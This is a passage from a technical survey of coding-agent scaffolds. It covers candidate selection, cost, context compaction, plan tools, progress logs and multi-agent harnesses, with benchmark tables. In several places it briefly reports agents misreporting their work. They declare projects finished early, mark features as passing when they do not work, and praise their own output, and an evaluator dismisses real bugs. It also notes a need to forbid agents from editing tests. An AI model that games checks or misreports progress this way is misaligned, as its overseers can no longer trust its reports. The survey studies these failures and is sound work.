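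Rubrics did better than generated tests for both models in the fourth experiment. Qwen3-32B's rate was 40.6% with rubrics and 33.6% with tests. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 prepared the tests and rubrics and GPT-5 judged, and both are much stronger than the models that wrote the patches. Sonnet 4.5 alone resolves 70.6% of the same benchmark in mini-SWE-agent. If a stronger model is available, asking it to solve the task may work better than asking it to choose among a weaker model's attempts.

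Prometheus combines a judge with a vote. Its stronger model answers the same selection question up to ten times, and the scaffold stops as soon as the remaining votes can't change the winner. If the first six votes agree, it skips the other four. Voting reduces the effect of random variation in the judge's answers but can't correct a mistake that the judge makes consistently.

### What the extra attempts cost

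Complete attempts are expensive. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DARS-Agent cost $12.24 a task, compared with $1.61 for a single attempt in the same improved version of SWE-agent. Over 300 tasks, DARS-Agent solved 43 more for about $3,190 extra. That is $74 for each additional task solved, compared with about $5 for each task solved by the single attempts.

Judging the attempts adds to their cost. In the 50-turn example with Opus 5.5, one attempt costs about $1.57 with caching, so eight cost about $12.60. A judge that reads only the patches adds a few cents, while one that reads all eight histories takes in 840,000 tokens and adds $3.36. *LatentSift* (2026) notes that the cost arises at different points in different systems. In SWE-Search it comes from scoring every node of the tree, and in CodeMonkeys from generating tests and having a model select the patch at the end.

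An alternative is to spend the same money on one longer attempt. *SWE-Master* (2026) raised the limits on turns and output for its trained model, giving it more room to explore the repository and write tests. The model reached 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

Published scores don't always show how many attempts a scaffold made. Aggarwal and colleagues call their 47% a "pass@1" rate, which usually means a single attempt, although their scaffold chose each patch from about ten candidates. Rombaut recommends reporting results for single and multiple attempts separately.

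### Adding one control rule at a time

Pan and colleagues tested retries and multiple candidates within one scaffold. They wrote the scaffold's working rules in a text document. A parent agent read it and started other agents to do the work, while ordinary code handled exact operations such as running tests. This let them add one module, a short set of rules, without changing the rest. All runs used GPT-5.4-mini in Codex CLI. The table gives the results on SWE-bench Verified.

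| Added module | Resolve rate | Agent calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 1.1 |
| Analyze each failure, then retry with a changed approach | 78.8% | 1.2 |
| Write down the evidence before answering | 75.8% | 1.2 |
| Keep the state of the task in files | 75.6% | 1.1 |
| Start extra agents when useful | 74.6% | 1.6 |
| Have a separate agent verify the answer | 73.2% | 2.3 |
| Compress the history | 72.0% | 2.2 |
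| Produce several candidates and choose one | 71.4% | 5.7 |
| Keep notes in a memory file | 70.2% | 1.3 |

The retry module allowed up to five attempts, each of which had to respond to the specific way the previous one failed. It gave the largest gain and hardly increased the number of agent calls, so any retries must have happened mostly within the same agent's conversation. The candidate module, which was meant to produce five different solutions by default, used five times as many agent calls and solved slightly fewer tasks. Most of the other differences in score were under three points and could easily be due to chance.

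The poor result for multiple candidates seems to conflict with the large gains in DARS-Agent and *SWE-World*. One likely reason is that GPT-5.4-mini already solved 73% of the tasks and failed mainly on hard ones, where further attempts tend to fail too. It also had to judge its own candidates without a trained judge. Pan and colleagues blame the cost of branching and its sensitivity to technical faults. They also found that, by their measure, only about a third of the information survived when one agent handed work to another on SWE-bench Verified, and a search with five candidates needs many more hand-offs than a retry.

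## Keeping a long history within the context window

When an agent retries within one conversation, each failed attempt stays in the history. On a long task, the files, search results, test logs and commands can outgrow the context window. Compaction shortens this history so the agent can continue.

### What fills the window

Tool results take up most of an agent's history. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied a Terminal-Bench scaffold in which tool results made up 56% of the history and tool calls another 28%. Tool calls can be long because the model sometimes writes a whole file inside a command.

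With a 7,000-token preamble and 2,000 tokens per turn, the history fills a 128,000-token window after about 60 turns and a million-token window after almost 500. The next call to the model then fails, and a scaffold without compaction stops, even if the agent has only one line left to change.

Agents often ran out of context when Nguyen and colleagues tested them on KernelBench, a benchmark that asks for faster code for graphics processors. With Kimi K2.7 and a 256,000-token window, 98% of the runs without compaction ended before their limit of 200 steps, at a median of 99 steps. The resulting programs ran 1.30 times as fast as the originals on average. With compaction at 128,000 tokens, the agents could continue, and after 200 steps their programs ran 2.23 times as fast as the originals on average.

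According to Barbaste and colleagues, Claude Code leaves a safety margin by compacting the history when it comes within 13,000 tokens of the usable limit. Mistral Vibe checks the length before each turn and can also compact in the middle of a turn if the history overflows. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that agents often compact well before the window is full, because models may become less accurate as their input grows.

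### How long inputs affect accuracy

This loss of accuracy is often called context rot, and its size depends on the task. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, tested GPT-5.4 on documents of 10,000 to 320,000 tokens. On RULER, which mostly asks a model to find facts hidden in a long text, GPT-5.4 scored 0.954 at both the shortest and longest lengths. On OOLONG-synth, which asks a model to classify many items and combine the results, its score fell from 0.718 at the shortest length to 0.479 at the longest.

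Length may not explain all of that fall. A longer OOLONG document contains more items to classify, so the model has more chances to make a mistake. Each score also comes from only 30 questions.

Experiments on coding agents provide little evidence that a long history does much harm by its length alone, at least up to about 128,000 tokens. Fan and colleagues found that, with a window of that size, compaction raised the average resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified by 2.7 points. But 8.7% of the runs without compaction overflowed the window, which could account for the whole gain.

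Nguyen and colleagues found mixed effects when they compacted the history at 16,000 tokens. Kimi K2.6's score rose from 59.2% to 61.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 but fell from 73.9% to 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Few of these runs had histories of several hundred thousand tokens, where context rot would probably be worse.

### Truncation, elision and recall

The simplest precaution is to limit the length of each tool result when it arrives, as with the 24,000-character limit described earlier. This prevents one huge log from filling the window, but many results of ordinary size can still fill it together.

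Elision removes the body of a tool result later, once the model has had a chance to use it. In the duration example, the scaffold could replace the 2,400 tokens from turn 2 with this marker:

`[output removed: 240 lines of durations.py; read the file again if needed]`

The model's request stays in the history, so the model still has a record of reading the file. It can usually get the text back by repeating the command, but it can't easily recover the output of a test that ran on an earlier version of the code.

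Most elision rules depend on age. SWE-agent keeps the latest tool results in full, while OpenCode, according to Rombaut, keeps the newest 40,000 tokens of tool output. But recent results can already be out of date. A rule that keeps the last five results would still include the turn 2 copy of `durations.py` in turn 6, even though the agent edited the file in turn 4. *StateTape* (2026) points out that existing methods don't use the agent's own edits to identify outdated results.

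Elision slows the growth of the history but does not stop it, because the model's own text and tool calls remain. If tool results make up 84% of a 2,000-token turn, about 350 tokens are left after elision, including the marker.

Elision with recall keeps the original result in storage and leaves a marker with an ID that the model can use to retrieve the full text through a tool call. *CADOC* (2026) similarly replaces the stored text with a short "card". The approach preserves output that the agent can't reproduce, but it helps only if the model retrieves the missing text when it needs it.

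### What summaries lose

Summarization can also shorten the model's own text and tool calls. When the history passes a threshold, the scaffold has a model summarize it, then replaces the older turns with the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that most popular agents do this. Fan and colleagues prompted the model to include the goal, the files examined or changed, progress, remaining work, errors, the current state and the next step.

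A summary of the duration example after turn 5 might read:

```
Goal: make parse_duration("1h30m") return 90.
Files: durations.py now adds up every number and unit.
Tests: 23 pass; a test for invalid text fails.
Next: fix the failure and rerun the tests.
```

Suppose a summary of the earlier history is accurate but leaves out that the failing test expects a `ValueError`. The model might make the function return `None` instead and need another test run to discover the mistake. If the summary left out a requirement that no test covered, the resulting mistake could reach the final patch.

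*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries lose exact values, exceptions and edge cases first. Better instructions can reduce these losses but can't eliminate them. *KVMem* (2026) explains that the summarizer must choose what to keep before later turns reveal what matters. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that the agent also can't detect an error from the summary alone.

Summaries can also make an agent less likely to check the original files. Nguyen and colleagues found that agents using Kimi K2.7 on SWE-bench Verified reread files 10.9 times per task without compaction. Three methods that visibly removed text added between 3.8 and 5.0 rereads per task, while summarization added only 2.35. Summarization was also the only method with which agents opened fewer new files.

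Nguyen and colleagues suggest that agents reread less after summarization because a plausible summary makes the model act as if it already had all the information. Fewer rereads could also mean that the summary contained what the agent needed. But summarization had the lowest resolve rate of the four methods, though the differences were small.

Information losses can accumulate over a long task, because each new summary usually includes the previous one. Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. Mistral Vibe puts the user's earlier messages back after each summary, so that the original request isn't lost. Gemini CLI makes another model call to check whether the summary omits important information. This can catch an omission while the original text is still available, but it makes each compaction more expensive.

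### Elision compared with summarization

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared the two methods in SWE-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Elision, which they call observation masking, kept the ten newest tool results. Summarization condensed 21 turns at a time and left the latest ten unchanged. The table gives resolve rates and average costs per task. An asterisk marks a resolve rate that differs significantly from the rate with the full history.

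| Model | Full history | Elision | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4%* ($0.24) | 31.4%* ($0.25) |

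Summarization showed no consistent advantage over elision. Both usually cut costs by about half, generally without lowering accuracy. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking enabled, which solved fewer tasks with either method.

Summarization cost more than elision with four of the five models. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7.2% of the total cost. Agents with summaries also tended to work longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off took an average of 52 turns with summarization and 44 with elision. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop.

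The best number of results to keep with elision depends on the scaffold. On 50 tasks in OpenHands, keeping ten results made performance much worse, while keeping 58 worked as well as summarization. One likely reason is that OpenHands keeps failed attempts with syntax errors in the history, whereas SWE-agent removes them, so ten results contain less useful information in OpenHands.

### The conflict with prompt caching

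Compaction changes the earlier part of the input, so the cache can't be reused from the first change onward. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) notes that a timestamp in the system prompt causes the same problem.

Suppose a history has 100,000 tokens, of which the first 10,000 are the preamble. At the Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, reading it all from the cache costs 2 cents a turn. If the scaffold removes a 2,000-token result right after the preamble, the provider must write the remaining 88,000 tokens to the cache again, which costs 44 cents. The shorter history saves only 0.04 cents a turn, so the edit takes about 1,000 turns to pay for itself.

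Cutting the whole history to 20,000 tokens at once is much cheaper. Writing the 10,000 tokens after the preamble costs 5 cents and each later turn saves 1.6 cents, so the change pays for itself in about three turns.

Summarizing the history adds the cost of a model call. If the scaffold puts the instruction to summarize at the end of the existing conversation, the provider can read the history from the cache, and compaction recovers its cost in about six turns. If the call uses a different system prompt, the provider has to process all 100,000 tokens again and charges the ordinary price of 40 cents for them, so breaking even takes about 30 turns.

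These prices also make it expensive to always keep exactly the last ten tool results, because removing one result every turn means the provider has to process about ten turns again each time. At 2,000 tokens per turn, this costs about 10 cents, as much as reading 500,000 tokens from the cache. The savings that Lindenbauer and colleagues measured might therefore disappear with Opus 5.5. They mention cache discounts of up to tenfold, while the discount for Opus 5.5 is twentyfold.

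A scaffold can avoid much of this cost by removing text in batches. SWE-agent has a setting that elides old text only once every few turns, so the earlier input stays the same in between. According to *CADOC*, a system called Self-GC edits the history only when the expected savings exceed the cost of breaking the cache. It therefore has to estimate how much more the agent will use the history.

Nguyen and colleagues designed CliffCompaction to change the history rarely. It lets the history grow to a threshold, then does the following:

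1. Keep the system prompt, the task and the most recent turns in full.
2. Delete older tool results longer than 500 characters.
3. Shorten older tool calls to about 150 characters and the model's reasoning to 300.
4. Discard whatever remains from the previous compaction.

The method never rewrites text and never compacts the same text twice, but information disappears after two compactions unless the agent repeats it before then.

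The table compares four methods, with compaction at 16,000 tokens on SWE-bench Verified and 128,000 on KernelBench. Without compaction, SWE-bench tasks cost an average of $0.24 with Kimi K2.7 and $0.15 with GLM 5.2.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified: Kimi K2.7 | SWE-bench Verified: GLM 5.2 | KernelBench: speedup with Kimi K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest turns continuously | 72.8% ($0.26) | 72.9% ($0.16) | 2.86 ($21.52) |
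| Summarization | 70.3% ($0.18) | 70.3% ($0.12) | 3.47 ($8.10) |
| Elision, then summarization | 71.0% ($0.20) | 72.7% ($0.12) | 3.33 ($12.84) |
| CliffCompaction | 71.3% ($0.19) | 72.6% ($0.12) | 3.58 ($8.32) |

Continuously dropping the oldest turns gave the highest resolve rates, but the differences were too small to show which method is most accurate. Dropping turns this way also cost more than using no compaction, and it was by far the most expensive method on KernelBench.

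CliffCompaction had a larger advantage in Claude Code with GLM 5.3 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The agent resolved 76.7% of tasks with CliffCompaction and 71.0% with Claude Code's own compaction at a similar history length. CliffCompaction's developers ran these tests themselves.

### Elision first, summarization later

A scaffold can combine the two methods by eliding old results first and summarizing only when elision no longer frees enough space. In a test on 50 tasks, Lindenbauer and colleagues elided old results from the start and summarized only after 43 more turns had accumulated. This cost 7% less than elision alone and 11% less than summarization alone. When they summarized after 21 turns instead, the combination lost its cost advantage.

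Fan and colleagues used the length of the history instead of the number of turns. Their scaffold takes these steps:

1. Add the latest turn to the history.
2. Protect the system prompt, the task and the most recent turns from any change. The recent turns can take up 30% of the usable window, and the last two are always protected.
3. If the history exceeds 60% of the window, elide the long tool results between the task and the recent turns, and store the originals for recall.
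4. If the history still exceeds 85% of the window, summarize the oldest unprotected turns and merge them with any earlier summary.

With a usable window of 100,000 tokens and the same 2,000-token turns as before, the history passes 60,000 tokens at turn 27. The last 15 turns are protected, so only the first 12 can have their tool results elided. This shortens the history to about 41,000 tokens, and the agent can continue for about ten turns before the next elision. The text that remains after elision would not need to be summarized until about turn 150. If tool results made up only 56% of each turn, the first summary would come at about turn 70.

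The next table shows the average resolve rates of the four models on SWE-bench Verified. "With compaction" is the average of four methods: elision, elision with recall, summarization, and the staged combination. The last two columns give the gain from compaction in percentage points.

| Window (tokens) | SWE-bench Verified: no compaction | SWE-bench Verified: with compaction | SWE-bench Verified: gain | Terminal-Bench: gain |
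|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 10% | 46% | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 | 34% | 50% | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96,000 | 45% | 51% | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 128,000 | 48% | 51% | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Compaction helped less with larger context windows, which fewer runs overflowed. Without compaction, 78.7% of SWE-bench runs overflowed the smallest window and 8.7% overflowed the largest; with compaction, none did. With the smallest window, compaction extended the median run from 20–30 turns to 50–180, depending on the model and method. The agents otherwise worked in much the same way, so compaction seems to have helped mainly by letting them finish.

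The choice of method had little effect on accuracy but some effect on cost. These are averages for SWE-bench Verified over all four models and all four window sizes:

| Method | Resolve rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | $0.96 |
| Elision | 49.0% | $1.41 |
| Elision with recall | 49.4% | $1.41 |
| Summarization | 49.6% | $1.31 |
| Staged combination | 49.2% | $1.21 |

Runs without compaction were cheapest because many ended early. The staged combination cost the least of the other four because it kept the history shorter than elision did and made fewer summary calls than summarization alone. Fan and colleagues list only one input price for each model, so these costs appear to leave out caching. A large cache discount could change the ranking.

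Models rarely used the recall tool. It was available in 64 settings, and in 36 of them no model called it. Adding recall to elision lowered the success rate by an average of 0.36 points across both benchmarks. Nemotron-3 30B called it most often, 4.3 times per task on Terminal-Bench with the smallest window, and scored 3.4 points lower there than with elision alone. An agent can usually read a file or run a command again, which probably leaves little need for a stored copy.

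### Shortening results by age

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a more gradual form of elision. When the input reaches half the context window, the scaffold starts shortening all but the four newest tool results. It keeps the beginning and end of each older result, within a length limit that halves each time the result's age doubles. In one Django task, the scaffold eventually cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512.

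The comparison used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The control was a version of the same scaffold that kept the full history and stopped when the context window was full. The table shows how many tasks each version solved.

| Benchmark | Window (tokens) | Tasks | Full history | Shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20,480 | 169 | 43 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43,008 | 169 | 76 | 87 |
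| SWE-bench Verified | 262,144 | 169 | 102 | 101 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 49,152 | 316 | 31 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 262,144 | 316 | 101 | 99 |
| FeatureBench | 47,104 | 183 | 2 | 3 |
| FeatureBench | 262,144 | 183 | 5 | 5 |

With the smallest window, the new version solved 29 more tasks, about half the difference between the control's results with the smallest and largest windows. With the largest window, it made no difference to the number of tasks solved, but the average share of required tests that passed on FeatureBench still rose from 23.9% to 30.7%.

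Some of the gains may come from changes other than shortening the history. The new version also responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled, and it prevented some common command errors. Lewis did not test these changes separately. But the gain in solved tasks disappeared with the largest window, even though all three changes were still switched on, so the extra space was probably the main benefit.

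The new version also did more work, because the control often stopped when its window filled. With the smallest window, the new version used 80.7 million input tokens over the 169 tasks, and the control used 37.8 million. The result therefore shows that an agent can achieve more when it can continue after its window fills, but not that it works more efficiently.

Three other models also solved more tasks with the smallest window. Devstral went from 22 to 53, Nemotron from 16 to 25, and Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54. All four were fairly small models whose weights Lewis stored at a reduced precision of four bits (quantization). A window of 20,480 tokens is also only about 2% of the size leading models now offer, so these gains may be uncommon with leading models.

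### Letting the model decide when to compact

A fixed threshold does not depend on what the agent is doing. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that waiting until the window is nearly full leaves outdated text in the input for too long, while compacting at regular intervals can interrupt unfinished work. In the duration example, a summary between turns 5 and 6 could remove the error message just before the model needed it. A summary after turn 7, when all the tests had passed, would do little harm.

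Some scaffolds let the model request compaction, as Cline does with its `condense` tool. In *Beyond Compaction*, the model uses a tool to mark the boundaries between parts of its work, and the scaffold uses these marks to decide what to remove.

Models may need training to use such tools well. Sandlund gave several models a long document and two tools, one for reading part of the document and one for passing a question to another copy of the model. Without training, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 sometimes tried to read the whole document at once, even when the prompt included a warning that it would not fit, or passed the original question to another copy unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 divided the work better but created so many copies that a test of 100 questions cost more than $300.

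Several projects now train models to manage an agent's history. *SWE-MeM* (2026) trains coding agents to do this themselves and describes two related systems. SWE-Compressor gives the model a compaction tool to call at suitable points, and Context Folding replaces the record of each finished subtask with a summary. AdaCoM and ContextCurator leave the main model unchanged and train a second model to edit its history. According to Sandlund, OpenAI and Cursor also included compaction in the training of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Composer.

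Sandlund trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on examples of dividing up long documents, with a limit of 8,000 tokens for each copy of the model. The table compares its OOLONG-synth scores with those of GPT-5.4, which received the whole document at once.

| Document length (tokens) | Trained Qwen3.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.606 | 0.718 |
| 40,000 | 0.535 | 0.600 |
| 80,000 | 0.561 | 0.539 |
| 160,000 | 0.464 | 0.556 |
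| 320,000 | 0.470 | 0.479 |

The small model came close to GPT-5.4 on some of the longer documents, though not at 160,000 tokens. On RULER, its score fell from 0.949 to 0.858 as the documents grew, while GPT-5.4's stayed about the same. A coding agent has a harder job than either model had here, because it must keep track of files that its own edits have changed since it read them, while these documents stay the same throughout.

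## Plans, progress records and subagents

When a scaffold compacts a long history, the model can lose track of what it has finished and what it still has to do. Some scaffolds therefore keep the state of the task outside the conversation. This can include a plan with the status of each step, a list of changed files, the latest test results, saved copies of the files (checkpoints), and a log that lets a new session (a conversation with the model that starts with an empty history) resume the work.

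### What each kind of record can recover

The simplest scaffolds keep only a flat list of messages. The table compares this list with OpenHands's event log and Cline's checkpoints, which Cline stores in a hidden Git repository separate from the project's.

| Record | Contents | What the agent or user can recover | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat message list | The messages in the order the model received them | Text that compaction has not overwritten | Any change to a file |
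| Event log | Every action and result, including those the scaffold no longer shows the model | The original text behind a summary | File changes, unless the scaffold repeats the commands |
| Git checkpoints | Copies of the project's files at successive steps | The exact files at an earlier step | Changes outside the project, such as an edited database |

An agent might delete a helper function in turn 30 and find in turn 45 that another file needs it. With a flat list, the agent can copy the function back only if the text is still in the history. An event log still contains the text if the agent ever read it. A checkpoint restores the file directly, but restoring only the files can confuse the model because its history still records the deletion. Cline lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both.

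A new session also needs to know why the files look as they do. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic employees, recommend a log with times that records what the agent tried, which bugs it found, and whether each fix worked. For a larger change to the duration library, adding days and weeks, the log might read:

```
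14:20  Added days and weeks to parse_duration.
14:26  Full suite: the command-line test fails. Help text lists only h and m.
14:31  Updated the help text. All 27 tests pass. Committed.
Next:  Accept "1 day" as well as "1d".
```

### A plan tool, step by step

A log records past work, while a plan lists the work that remains. In the scaffold that Fan and colleagues built, the plan tool works as follows:

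1. The system prompt tells the model to begin any task of about three or more steps by writing a plan.
2. If no plan exists yet, the scaffold adds a reminder to write one before doing anything else.
3. The model calls `update_plan` with a list of steps and marks exactly one as in progress.
4. The scaffold stores the list and adds the current version to the model's input on every later turn.
5. When the model finishes a step or discovers new work, it sends the complete list again, which replaces the old one.

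Partway through the change to the duration library, the model might receive this plan:

```
[completed]    Find every caller of parse_duration
[in progress]  Add days and weeks to the parser
[pending]      Update the command-line help
[pending]      Run the full test suite
```

The scaffold keeps the plan separate from the history, so compaction can't remove it and old copies don't accumulate. But the model sets each step's status itself, so it can mark "Run the full test suite" as completed even if the tests never ran.

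### Who benefits from a plan

Fan and colleagues tested the same four models with and without this planning system, using their dedicated tools and a 128,000-token window. The table gives success rates and average costs per task.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified: no plan | SWE-bench Verified: plan | Terminal-Bench: no plan | Terminal-Bench: plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% ($0.02) | 25.2% ($0.09) | 9.0% ($0.08) | 13.5% ($0.14) |
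| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% ($0.25) | 44.0% ($0.34) | 28.1% ($0.38) | 28.1% ($0.28) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% ($3.31) | 65.8% ($2.33) | 46.1% ($2.52) | 44.9% ($2.43) |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% ($4.65) | 68.6% ($3.14) | 39.3% ($3.71) | 37.1% ($2.22) |

Only the smallest model's gain of 11.6 points on SWE-bench Verified was statistically significant. Without a plan, half of its attempts ended within five turns, and 68.6% ended without editing a file. With a plan, the median attempt lasted 40 turns, and 27.8% ended without an edit. The plan may have helped mainly by giving the model a next step on every turn. If so, a simple reminder to continue might have produced some of the same gain, but the experiment did not include one.

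With a plan, the two strongest models solved slightly fewer SWE-bench tasks, ten fewer for one (2.0 percentage points) and two fewer for the other (0.4 points), but their costs fell by about 30%. Nemotron-3 550B's median attempt dropped from 108 turns to 74, mostly because the agent spent fewer turns checking its work after an edit. Its cost per solved task fell from $4.88 to $3.54.

The benefit of a plan did not shrink steadily as models became stronger. With a plan, Nemotron-3 120B cost more to run on SWE-bench Verified, and the share of attempts that ended without an edit rose from 15.6% to 24.4%. The experiment tested only one set of planning instructions, so a different plan tool might suit this model better.

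### Noticing repeated calls

An agent can follow its plan and still get stuck on one step. Rombaut cites a study by Bouzenia and Pradel in which agents in failed attempts often repeated cycles of actions without adapting to the results. He also cites a study by Majgaonkar and colleagues in which failed attempts were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones.

The repetition detector that Fan and colleagues use, described earlier, counts only consecutive calls to the same tool with exactly the same arguments. If the calls keep failing, it reminds the model to read the error and try something different, and if they succeed, it reminds the model that it already has the result and should move on. A command that the permission system blocks doesn't count towards the failures that end an attempt.

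Exact matching makes false alarms rare. An agent that reads a long file in several parts uses different arguments each time, so it doesn't trigger the detector. But the detector misses an agent that alternates between two failing commands or changes one irrelevant option each time. A looser rule would catch more of these loops but might interrupt useful work, such as repeatedly checking whether a server has started. Every setting in the experiment included the detector, so the results don't show how much it helped.

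### A feature list for work that spans many sessions

Large projects can take many sessions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes two common failures that compaction did not prevent when Claude built web applications this way. Sometimes the agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, leaving undocumented code for the next session. Later in a project, an agent would see that much of the application already worked and declare the job finished.

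Anthropic's solution begins with a setup session, which uses a special prompt. The agent writes a script that starts the application, creates a progress file, makes a first Git commit and expands the user's request into a list of features. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 entries, all marked as failing. An entry for the duration library might look like this:

`{"description": "Accept days", "steps": ["Parse 2d", "Check that the result is 2880"], "passes": false}`

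According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's method, each later session then follows a routine:

1. Read the progress file, the Git history and the feature list.
2. Start the application and check that its basic functions still work.
3. Choose one feature that does not pass yet.
4. Build the feature and test it in a browser, as a user would.
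5. Mark it as passing, commit the code and update the progress file.

The check in step 2 stops the agent from building on code that an earlier session broke, and the commits let it return to a working version. Browser testing matters because the agent had often marked features as complete after running unit tests, even though they didn't work for a user. Browser testing still missed some bugs. For example, the tool couldn't display the browser's own alert boxes, and features that used them had more bugs.

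Anthropic stored the feature list as JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown one. It also included a strongly worded instruction in the prompt not to remove or edit tests. As ZenML points out, Anthropic published no completion rates, costs or comparison with a simpler method, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Other scaffolds record progress in an issue tracker. In Gorinova and colleagues' NS2, one agent splits a feature into smaller GitHub issues and others implement each issue in a separate session. Further agents review the results and decide whether the work moves forward or goes back for revision.

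### A planner, a builder and an evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026), a post on Anthropic's engineering blog, describes a later scaffold that divides the work among three agents. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification but leaves out most technical details, because a mistake there could affect everything built afterward. The builder writes the application, and the evaluator uses it through a browser and reports what doesn't work.

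In the original version, the builder worked in "sprints" of one feature each. Before each sprint, the builder and the evaluator agreed on a contract that listed what the feature had to do and how to test it. They negotiated by writing files for each other to read. The evaluator then graded the result on several criteria and sent the work back to the builder if any score was below the minimum.

A separate evaluator was necessary because the models tended to praise their own work. But the evaluator was also too lenient at first. It found real bugs, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgments he disagreed with, and revised its prompt over several rounds.

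He compared this scaffold with a single agent by asking each to build a program for creating retro video games. He then used a simplified version of the scaffold to build a music editor.

| Project | Model | Duration | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker, one agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 minutes | $9 | The editors opened, but characters didn't respond to the controls |
| Game maker, three agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 hours | $200 | The games were playable, with some faults in the physics |
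| Music editor, three agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 | The user could produce a short piece of music, but several features were basic |

The contract for the game maker's level editor alone had 27 criteria, and their detail led to specific bug reports. In one case, a request to reorder animation frames failed because the server treated the word "reorder" as a frame's ID number.

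Evaluation and the further building it led to made up about 43% of the cost of the music editor. The planner cost $0.46, three rounds of building cost $113.85 and three rounds of evaluation cost $10.39. Of the building cost, $42.77 went on the second and third rounds, which followed from the evaluator's reports.

That work fixed important gaps. After the first round, the user couldn't move audio clips along the timeline. After the second, the record button changed appearance but didn't record anything. The evaluator could operate every control but couldn't hear the result, and Prabaker and Wilson describe the music as poor.

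### Removing parts as models improve

Each part of these scaffolds compensates for a weakness in the model, so a better model may not need it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it neared its context limit, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". The company's engineers responded with context resets, which end the session and start a new one with a written handover. According to Rajasekaran, Opus 4.5 largely didn't have this problem, so he removed the resets and relied on compaction instead.

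With Opus 4.6, he also removed the sprints, and the builder worked coherently for more than two hours without them. The evaluator now checked the application after each full round of building instead of after each feature. He kept the planner because the builder produced fewer features without it. The evaluator still helped with work the builder could barely do alone, but it only added cost on easier work.

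Rajasekaran first tried removing many parts at once. The results got worse, and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so he began removing one at a time. This resembles an ablation, but he judged the applications himself and reported no scores or repeated runs.

Anthropic's accounts differ on when the resets became unnecessary. Prabaker and Wilson report that Opus 4.5 had context anxiety and that it disappeared with Opus 4.6, while *Scaling Managed Agents* and Rajasekaran attribute the problem to Sonnet 4.5. Prabaker and Wilson recommend testing the model on the task at hand to decide whether resets are needed. Several newer Claude models have appeared since these experiments, so developers may be able to remove still more of the scaffold.

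### Sixteen agents writing a C compiler

Several agents can also work at the same time. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes how 16 agents running Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. Each agent had its own container and its own copy of the repository, and a simple loop started a new session whenever one ended.

No agent coordinated the others. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder, such as `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt`. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only one claim, and the other agent had to choose another task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded its own changes and deleted the file.

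The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. But the compiler relied on GCC, an established C compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors. The programs it compiled also ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off.

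Parallel work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could fix a different one. It stalled when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC to divide the work. A test script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were not the problem. If it failed, the script could switch some of those files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. Different agents could then find different bugs. The method depended on having a correct compiler to compare against, which few software projects have.

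The test script also had to suit agents with no memory of earlier sessions. It printed only a few lines and saved the rest to a log. A fast mode ran 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent had its own fixed sample, so it could notice when a change broke something, and the agents together covered more of the tests.

### What a subagent receives and returns

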